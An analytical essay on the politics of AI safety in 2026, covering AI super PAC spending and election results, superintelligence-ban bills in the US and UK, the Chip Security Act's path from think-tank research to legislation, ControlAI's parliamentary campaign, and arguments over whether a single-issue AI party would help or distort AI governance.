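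Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, HR NEWS reported. Leading the Future's network had spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of spending on his side depend on which groups are included. FEC-based totals for the Public First network come to about $13.2 million, while NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs that favour AI safety, including Dream NYC, whose two largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee.

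The side that spent more lost, but Lasher was the favourite. The governor and the retiring incumbent endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him.

Some observers concluded that the attacks had helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. His reason, according to a news report on Encode AI's website, was that Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not.

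The polls are weaker evidence of a backlash than Calvin suggests. Groups backing Bores spent at least $13 million telling voters about him while his support was growing, and that spending may have helped him more than the attacks did.

The result also made little difference to AI policy, because Lasher promised to pursue the same regulations and said he would not let either company guide his decisions. Dozens of Democrats won in November on platforms hostile to the technology industry, although Bores had feared that the result would frighten other candidates away from the subject. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

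### The November results

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress and 10 won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed 48 and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when the figures appeared. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of California's vetoed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both probably know more about AI regulation than most of their new colleagues.

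Public First had more success backing Democrats than Republicans. Gage lists four Democrats who won, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, and four Republicans who lost, two in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida. Among the Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Public First's candidate in Florida, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary.

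Leading the Future's successes came mostly in safe seats. Gage counts three competitive general elections that the network chose to enter, and its candidates lost all three. The most surprising loser was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. The network and a closely linked super PAC spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the count.

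Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both sought to punish candidates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten candidates, not eleven.

Published totals for the money differ widely. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited a figure of $43.3 million from the research group OpenSecrets. After the election, NDTV Profit reported sums for the two main networks that add up to about $117 million.

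| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public, from OpenSecrets | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races, to June | $43.3 million |
| HR NEWS, from The Intercept | The two largest networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million |
| Gage, from Transformer | Spending by all AI-focused super PACs for or against federal candidates, to 6 November | $72.3 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own figures (over $63 million), and Leading the Future (at least $54 million) | about $117 million |

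Transformer, an AI newsletter, takes its data from FEC filings, according to its *About This Tracker*. Those filings exclude state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, and much of what nonprofits spend on issue ads. These omissions probably explain a good part of the gap, and the groups' own figures may also include staff and other costs.

Even the largest figure for Public First, $63 million, falls within the $36 million to $90 million that Kuperman's data suggested a new party might need to win 5% of the presidential vote. A party with that share would probably have no seats in Congress. If Public First's money decided only two or three of its ten victories, it still gained more votes in Congress than the party would have.

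### Why the win rates mislead

A fund can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who would win anyway. Before the Texas primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, and both won outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that neither contest was close, since Texas holds a run-off unless someone gets more than half the vote. Laurie Buckhout won her primary in North Carolina but lost in November, although Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) had described the three primary victories as all but guaranteeing three new friends in Congress.

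By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, CNBC reported. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Kovacevich noted that AI groups usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Among Public First's early successes, its money is most likely to have mattered for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge from the left with more than $1.6 million in help from the group. Industry groups did worse where they took more risk. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries and lost most of the contests (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

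Neither network spent much on the autumn's competitive races. The Intercept's analysis, which HR NEWS summarised shortly before the election, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Public First spent nothing on the general election until a few days before 26 October, and had spent $1.1 million by that date. Many of its winning candidates in November had therefore received its help months earlier, in primaries.

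Democrats won the November elections in a landslide, with more than 40 House seats changing hands. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The Ohio Senate races suggest how much the national mood matters. Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, when Fairshake spent $40 million against him, but won in 2026 even though it spent $64 million.

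In a Democratic landslide, a group that supports Democrats or attacks Republicans in close races will look effective. Nine of the punishing groups' ten defeated targets were Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the landslide cannot explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. His defeat is the most promising evidence for the strategy, although one race cannot show that the spending caused it.

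The results are even harder to read as verdicts on AI because both networks' advertisements mostly avoided the subject. An advertisement from Leading the Future's side called Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, and one for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon praised her for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such candidates can win without voters having thought about AI, but they may still be grateful for the money because they know where it came from.

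A better test would compare candidates who received money with similar candidates who did not. Suppose Democrats in twenty similar swing districts improved on their party's previous result by six points on average, and a Democrat with Public First's support in another such district improved by eight. The money might explain the extra two points, unless the group had picked a better candidate. Primaries are more useful than general elections here, because a national swing between the parties does not favour one Democrat over another. The most convincing test would be to list forty close primaries and fund candidates in twenty of them, chosen at random. A fund would learn a great deal from this, but it would have to stay out of races it badly wanted to win.

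Donors ultimately care about what members do in office. The same comparison would show whether members whom Leading the Future helped are more willing than similar colleagues to block state AI laws. The early signs are mixed. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, stressed innovation and competitiveness after his win. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in the race for governor of Florida, supported state AI regulation, which its donors oppose. But Leading the Future has an easier task than groups trying to pass AI legislation, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and a few well-placed allies may be enough to stop or weaken it.

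### AI money on both sides

Public First's funding raises the suspicion that the group serves Anthropic's commercial interests. As of June 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios. By September it had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. HR NEWS describes the contest as one part of the AI industry against another, with commercial interests on both sides. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects companies that are already large, which now include Anthropic. Public First has also received millions of dollars from donors whose names are not public, which is awkward for a group that demands openness from AI companies.

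Carson's reply, given to the Los Angeles Times, is that Leading the Future's attempt to repeat the crypto campaign forced supporters of regulation to respond. A donor quoted in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* likewise said he gave to counteract the industry's political spending, and thought it fairly standard to use a structure that hides some donors. The article calls for the groups to disclose more, but accepts that secret donations are a different kind of danger from secretly built AI.

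The companies say they are independent of the political groups. HR NEWS, citing The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This is only partly reassuring, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees up money for campaigns. Guardrails Alliance avoids company money and relies on unions and individuals, but some of those individuals work in the AI industry.

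For people who want to stop superintelligence altogether, Public First's programme matters more than its donors' motives. Anthropic could comply with transparency rules, chip controls and state laws and keep building more capable models, which it could not do under a ban. The election of a candidate backed by Public First is therefore weak evidence of how the new member would vote on a ban.

### Politicians who acted without a rival AI party

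The proposal to ban superintelligence reached Congress through politicians who already had seats. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

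The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to keep anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, MeriTalk reports.

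The ban covers more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only equals people at many tasks would meet the first test, although most definitions of superintelligence require it to be far better. Companies might reasonably ask whether products already on sale would qualify.

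Sanders and Casar took up the cause when no AI party was threatening to take their votes, so politicians evidently do not need such a rival to act. But the bill has not become law, and Kuperman's marijuana example shows that a policy can have sponsors and public support for years without passing Congress. Party leaders can also discourage candidates from discussing AI. Bores wrote that the Democratic leadership had told those in competitive seats to avoid it.

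William Lawrence, the Democratic candidate against Representative Tom Barrett in one of the country's most closely contested districts, in Michigan, proposed a moratorium on developing advanced AI models. His Stop Tech Overreach Plan also called for independent safety reviews, treaty talks with other powers, and a federal jobs programme funded by a tax on AI profits, according to WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program*. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone would be too great, because consumer law keeps products off the market for far smaller risks of a fatal accident.

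Barrett's spokesman agreed on the need for an aggressive AI policy and said Barrett was considering international treaties. Barrett had already introduced a bill against offensive lethal AI weapons. Lawrence won after Tomorrow Together campaigned against Barrett, and the national mood was on the Democrats' side. Supporters of a pause gained a strong ally but lost a Republican who might have helped with a treaty. Abdul El-Sayed, who had also called for a pause on advanced models, won Michigan's Senate seat on the same day.

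Republican voters have also backed such candidates. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia won his contest for the Utah state Senate in June after months of public defiance over AI safety.

More British parties took up the subject in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%. The Green Party proposed a five-point plan, described in a Sky News report on Radio Royal's website. The party wants a worldwide body to oversee AI, a legal ban on autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, public money for AI that serves the public good, protections that keep key workplace decisions in human hands, and British AI infrastructure to end reliance on American companies. It did not say how it would pay for the infrastructure.

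Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, agreed with the call for regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords and meaningless phrases". Apart from the proposed world body, little of the plan deals directly with losing control of AI. Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour Party, went further. He proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligent systems and said about 50 colleagues supported it. Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former minister, called for a treaty.

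The Greens hoped to put pressure on the government, much as an AI party would. They already had MPs and a working group on technology, and could produce a plan within days of the warnings. They also had many other priorities, and their announcement covered jobs and dependence on American suppliers as well as human extinction.

### Voter pledges in Britain and a party in Sweden

Voters can also pressure existing parties without donating. ASVA, the British campaign that counts worried voters in each constituency, offers two pledges. The stronger one commits signers to vote, or withhold their vote, as ASVA recommends, while the weaker one commits them only to give its recommendations substantial weight. ASVA bases its recommendations on a scorecard that grades candidates from A to F. Its demands include licences for advanced systems, limits on computing power, and a regulator that can halt unsafe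 development.

In a close seat, this would not take many people. If the leading candidate is 800 votes ahead, 401 of their supporters could reverse the result by switching to the runner-up, whereas it would take 801 staying at home. But fewer votes are at risk than there are signatures. Someone who already supported the runner-up adds nothing by signing, and anyone can withdraw the pledge or secretly break it in the polling booth. A candidate would have to guess how many signatories would change their vote, and the weaker pledge gives almost no basis for that guess.

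Swedish campaigners instead formed a party, RegleraAI.nu ("regulate AI now"), which calls itself a single-issue party and has no ties to existing ones. Axel Wennström, an AI safety engineer in San Francisco, founded it and leads it with Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer. The party warned on its website that the 2026 parliamentary election could be Sweden's last. It wants Sweden to set up a national AI safety institute and to press the United States and China for an international agreement that bans superintelligence and pauses reckless development.

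This party is built on fear of losing control of AI, and Kuperman could not find one like it in 2025. Sweden's proportional system gives it a better chance than an American party would have, but it would still need 4% of the national vote to be sure of seats. Swedish voters use printed party ballots, and the party's website asked volunteers to help distribute them. The party's declared goal is to make Sweden take the risks seriously, which a larger party could achieve by adopting its demands. However, its supporters have to give up their say in which larger party governs, while someone who signs ASVA's pledge can still vote for a party that might form a government.

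## The case for a think tank in place of a party

RegleraAI.nu needs 4% of the Swedish vote to be sure of seats, while a think tank can start with a few researchers and a grant. Supporters of the think tank approach say it also meets a need that a party would not, because many legislators who want to act on AI do not know what to ask for. A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff to cover every subject, and few of them could define a dangerous AI system in words that would hold up in court. A think tank can write that definition, estimate what a rule would cost, and respond when the companies' engineers call it unworkable.

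An institute can do this for every party because it doesn't compete with them for seats, and it can carry on after a change of government. Less than eight weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, sent his administration advice on its planned AI strategy. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) presented its proposals as ways to build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries, aims the new government shared. A party that had just campaigned against Trump would have found it harder to get his administration to listen.

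### From a research question to a clause

A think tank's work usually starts with a question narrow enough to answer. Researchers publish a paper and brief officials and legislators' staff on it. Lawyers turn the paper's recommendation into a draft clause, and experts testify when a committee takes it up. Meanwhile, a specialist may be working in a legislator's office as a fellow, with an outside body paying their salary for a year or two. The Chip Security Act, an American bill meant to reveal where advanced AI chips go after export, went through most of these steps.

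IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024, examined ways a government could check a chip's location without trusting its owner. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. People worried about losing control of AI favour the idea because a government that wanted to limit the training of powerful models would need to know where the chips were.

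Researchers then had to show that the problem was serious and the remedy affordable. IAPS worked with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on a paper documenting evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of chips to China. It also estimated that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which endorsed the bill, valued the chips diverted to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion.

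The draft clause reached Congress in May 2025 in the *Chip Security Act* (US Congress, 2025), which would require the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms". Republican Tom Cotton leads the bill in the Senate, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead it in the House. When a House committee took it up in March 2026, FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, urged members to vote for it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also argued for it. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that it had a rare chance to strengthen the export-control system.

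The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had told him privately, but not in writing, that it could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that having chips signal their location would cost less than the other methods the bill allows, which are site inspections and sworn statements from companies.

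All this work might still have failed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the annual defence bill. Then in November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling, though the company says it obeys the export rules. Democrats had also just won control of Congress. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, and the scandal gave their sponsors new momentum, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

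Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the three bills in the final text. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress still has to pass the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign it with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

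This is a good example of the case for think tanks, with some reservations. When the political opportunity came, the sponsors had a text that could withstand the industry's objections, and negotiators barely changed it. But no public evidence shows that the IAPS paper caused the bill, or that a placed fellow worked on it. Most of the bill's support also comes from rivalry with China. The bill would allow chips to be located but not switched off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to run advanced chips.

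### Research, advocacy and lobbying

AI institutes differ in how openly they ask for something.

| Type of body | Examples | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), IAPS | Papers, briefings and trained specialists |
| Advocacy institute | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | Public statements, media work and briefings built around a demand |
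| Body that drafts and lobbies | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Model bills, endorsements and meetings with legislators' staff |

GovAI began at Oxford University and trains researchers as well as publishing their work. Its graduates, like those of similar institutes, may go on to work in government. People also move from government to think tanks. The experts listed in IAPS's *Compute Policy* include a former head of AI policy at the British Treasury and a former adviser at the US Commerce Department. Such people know which official will have to apply a rule, which is hard to learn from outside government.

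This kind of influence is hard to trace. In July 2026 Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI systems, and a Commons committee published much the same conclusion the next day, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The briefing came too late to shape the report, though earlier conversations might have.

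Lobbying groups leave clearer evidence because they name the bill they want. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, praised the committees that passed the chip bills and asked Congress for more money to enforce export controls. ControlAI fits two of the categories because it campaigns publicly and writes legislation.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI began contacting British legislators in late 2024 with no connections in Parliament and about three staff assigned to the work. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The post was written by members of a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and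 they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

Staff wrote to legislators, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. Two staff members led most of the early briefings together, as García Martínez describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just under half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. With more than 160 meetings, that would account for around 80 signatures. The other signatories added their names by email or before their meeting began.

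The campaign became easier as it grew. Supporters introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to get involved once people they trusted had done so, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Voters played a smaller part. They sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them.

The statement signed by 125 legislators says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Fewer legislators have backed a ban, which is a larger commitment. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support one, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

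They were backing a bill that ControlAI drafted with parliamentary lawyers and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, and would ban systems able to seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. This test is narrower than the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system could do such damage before it did any, which is probably why the bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence.

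ControlAI also helped Sobel draft an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. In the Lords, the peer who opened a debate in January 2026 thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Ministers have so far adopted none of these proposals. The government refused to support Sobel's bill but said it was exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). It also rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support. The signatories include roughly 46 MPs, about 7% of the Commons,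 and they have not threatened to vote against the government on other matters.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, one of eight that lgonza compares with ControlAI's, shows how much further a campaign can get with public pressure. ControlAI gathered its signatures quickly for a small team working on an unfamiliar subject, but the Big Ask had voters' support. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began.

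ControlAI also works mostly with backbenchers, while companies talk to ministers. According to government records, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, more than all non-industry groups combined.

The government's position has nevertheless shifted. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop unsafe development. The committee's members come from three parties. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the subject. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his alarm to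 conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, a government research body. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and may have made it more receptive, but in this account the decisive advice came from government scientists and the companies.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried to do similar work in Washington. It drafted a model law that would have required licences for the most dangerous systems and given officials emergency powers to halt them, and its staff took their proposals to congressional offices. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, did not expect Congress to pass the law soon, but he wanted members to understand it in advance so they could turn to it in a crisis, much as the sponsors of the chip bills had a text ready in November 2026.

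The centre ran out of money in 2025 after it failed to persuade the field's usual donors to fund it. Green-Lowe argued in a series of posts that these donors were paying for too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He thought good proposals were going unused because nobody had the job of taking them to Congress.

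Green-Lowe was asking for money at the time, and the closure does not prove his point, since donors may have doubted his organisation rather than advocacy in general. Still, given his ratio, it is fair to ask what the researchers' work is for if so few people carry it to legislators. The closure also qualifies the claim that institutes outlast governments, because an institute can survive an election more easily than a party can but may still close if a donor stops funding it.

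Green-Lowe also insisted that advocates endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He criticised colleagues who had pressed President Biden for an executive order on AI, which needed no Republican votes and which Trump repealed when he returned to office. Nonpartisan experts who rely too heavily on whoever is in power can therefore end up on one side of a party dispute.

### Experts whom nobody has to obey

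Ministers can ignore a good briefing without losing votes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has already tried to regulate AI through a few well-connected experts, and that this is not working. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told the newsletter that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape what it does. He thinks arguments about safety will never match the industry's money unless the people making them have allies with power of their own.

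Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, defends the experts. He thinks the movement's best assets are their credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and fears that a clumsy popular campaign would damage both. He also thinks a movement that took up data centres and child safety as well might win a large following and then drop its demands about extinction. He concedes that there is a wide gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

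The evidence from chip policy partly supports each of them. Experts made the bill credible, but it advanced fastest after a scandal and an election changed what legislators stood to gain. Leicht's approach works best where another powerful group already wants the rule, as opponents of China wanted chip controls, but no comparable group wants a ban on superintelligence.

### Who pays the experts

The field is small and depends on a few donors. Stephen McAleese counted about 45 organisations and 500 people working on AI safety outside technical research in 2025. The largest grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz. If Moskovitz ran for the Democratic nomination, as Kuperman has urged, the institutes he funds would all find it harder to persuade Republicans that they were nonpartisan. The Future of Life Institute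 is another major funder, and its grantees include the centre that publishes Transformer, so some of the journalism about these organisations is partly funded by one of their own funders.

When several institutes share a donor and reach the same conclusion, people may suspect that they are repeating the donor's view. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit whose AI fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also warned that licences for advanced AI could protect leading companies, some of which had financial ties to the same network of donors.

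Horizon replied that it does not promote a policy agenda, and that its funders do not choose or direct the fellows. Its defenders could add that industry was funding fellows too. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a long-established science fellowship.

The reporting showed who paid the fellows, but it did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to please a donor. Fellows may still promote a funder's views without being told to, because a programme can select people who already hold them. Both the public and any office that employs a fellow should at least know who pays the fellow's salary and which other organisations the donor supports.

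More donors would make an institute less dependent on foundations, and the politics of 2026 brought new money into the cause. But much of that money went to election campaigns, and a large part came from Anthropic. An institute that took Anthropic's money would be accepting funds from a company it hoped to see regulated.

### Whether political will is now the bottleneck

In mid-2026 the director of a French think tank took Green-Lowe's complaint further, arguing that a lack of political will, and no longer a lack of research, was holding back AI governance. The director admitted having a stake in this, since the think tank does the kind of advocacy the argument favours.

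Much of the argument rests on measures that experts already recommend but nobody enforces. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments carry on roughly as they are, and about 19% under a strong international agreement. He had earlier estimated 7% for the risk under such an agreement. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest how much he thinks politics could achieve.

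The director would concentrate on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide policy, and would brief them repeatedly, since a single conversation rarely changes a mind. Many of them have never heard the case for worrying about loss of control, partly because institutes soften their message to keep their access. For example, about ten organisations named no specific risk in a joint submission they drafted for an international consultation, though most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI.

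The remedy would be at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. On Green-Lowe's figures, equal numbers would mean moving about 73 of the 202.5 researchers into advocacy. It seems research could spare that many, but the chip bill is a reason not to move many more. Because somebody had studied the method of tracking and its cost, the bill's supporters could answer the charge that tracking was unworkable. A treaty on superintelligence would raise harder questions about inspection, and an advocate who couldn't answer them would lose the argument to the companies' engineers.

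Attention to AI risk seems able to grow without a party. By the director's count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so by late 2027. But the director counted only about three who had proposed serious legislation.

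## The case that a party would distort the governance of AI

Legislators can now take up AI risk without appearing to help a rival party. Some people in the AI safety movement fear that a party founded on the issue would change that. Critics outside the movement think such a party would write crude rules, neglect harms that AI already causes, or protect the largest companies. Others object that no national party could restrain a race between countries.

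### How opposition becomes a party position

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish between two kinds of issue. Officials, committees and interest groups settle the first kind among themselves, usually through small technical changes. Party leaders fight over the second kind in public, and policy on it can swing suddenly. A party built on AI risk would make AI risk an issue of the second kind.

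To draw voters away from their usual parties, an AI party would accuse those parties of ignoring the danger, and their leaders would respond. Most voters have no settled view on policies such as outside audits of AI models, and would adopt the view of politicians they trust. A legislator who had quietly favoured audits would then seem to be helping an opponent, and might face a primary challenger who said so. A large party might even gain from the quarrel. If the AI party drew mainly on Democrats, a Republican's loud attacks would publicise it and help it take votes from the Democrats.

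If a party made AI risk a partisan issue, federal legislation on it would be harder to pass in the United States. Because the Senate's 60-vote hurdle remains and Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029, measures with support in both parties have the best chance even after the Democratic victories of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. Safeguards against superintelligence would also have to survive every later change of government.

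Defenders of a party can reply that AI is becoming a partisan issue without one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, and that November Weigel still found worry about AI in both parties. By September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu 2026) described consensus on federal rules that year as almost unimaginable. After the midterms Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted her party to open the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. If the two large parties are dividing over AI anyway, a separate party could give worried Republicans an alternative.

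Electoral pressure may also move opponents towards regulation. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted in October that a Democratic wave big enough to win the Senate could push Republicans to back tougher AI bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The wave came, but the new Congress does not meet until January, so his prediction is untested. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had earlier welcomed data centres but froze their new grid connections in August. He was responding to requests for more than five times the grid's record demand, a more tangible problem than losing control of AI. American environmentalists lost most of their Republican allies, which is a reason to doubt that pressure always works this way.

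### A computing limit in a manifesto

A party needs positions on schools and taxes as well as AI, and its demands must be simple enough to fit on a leaflet. But rules for AI depend on definitions and measurements that can go out of date within months. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed limits on computing "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

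Such limits count the arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, that a company uses to train a model. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Campaigners might like such a number because it sounds precise and gives companies little room to argue.

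Suppose that at the end of 2026 a party drafts a manifesto for the November 2028 election and promises to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this figure grows about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, companies would pass the limit within about a year, and by election day the largest runs would be three to four times the limit. The ban would then cover runs of a size companies had already completed, and candidates would have to explain whether existing models must come off the market.

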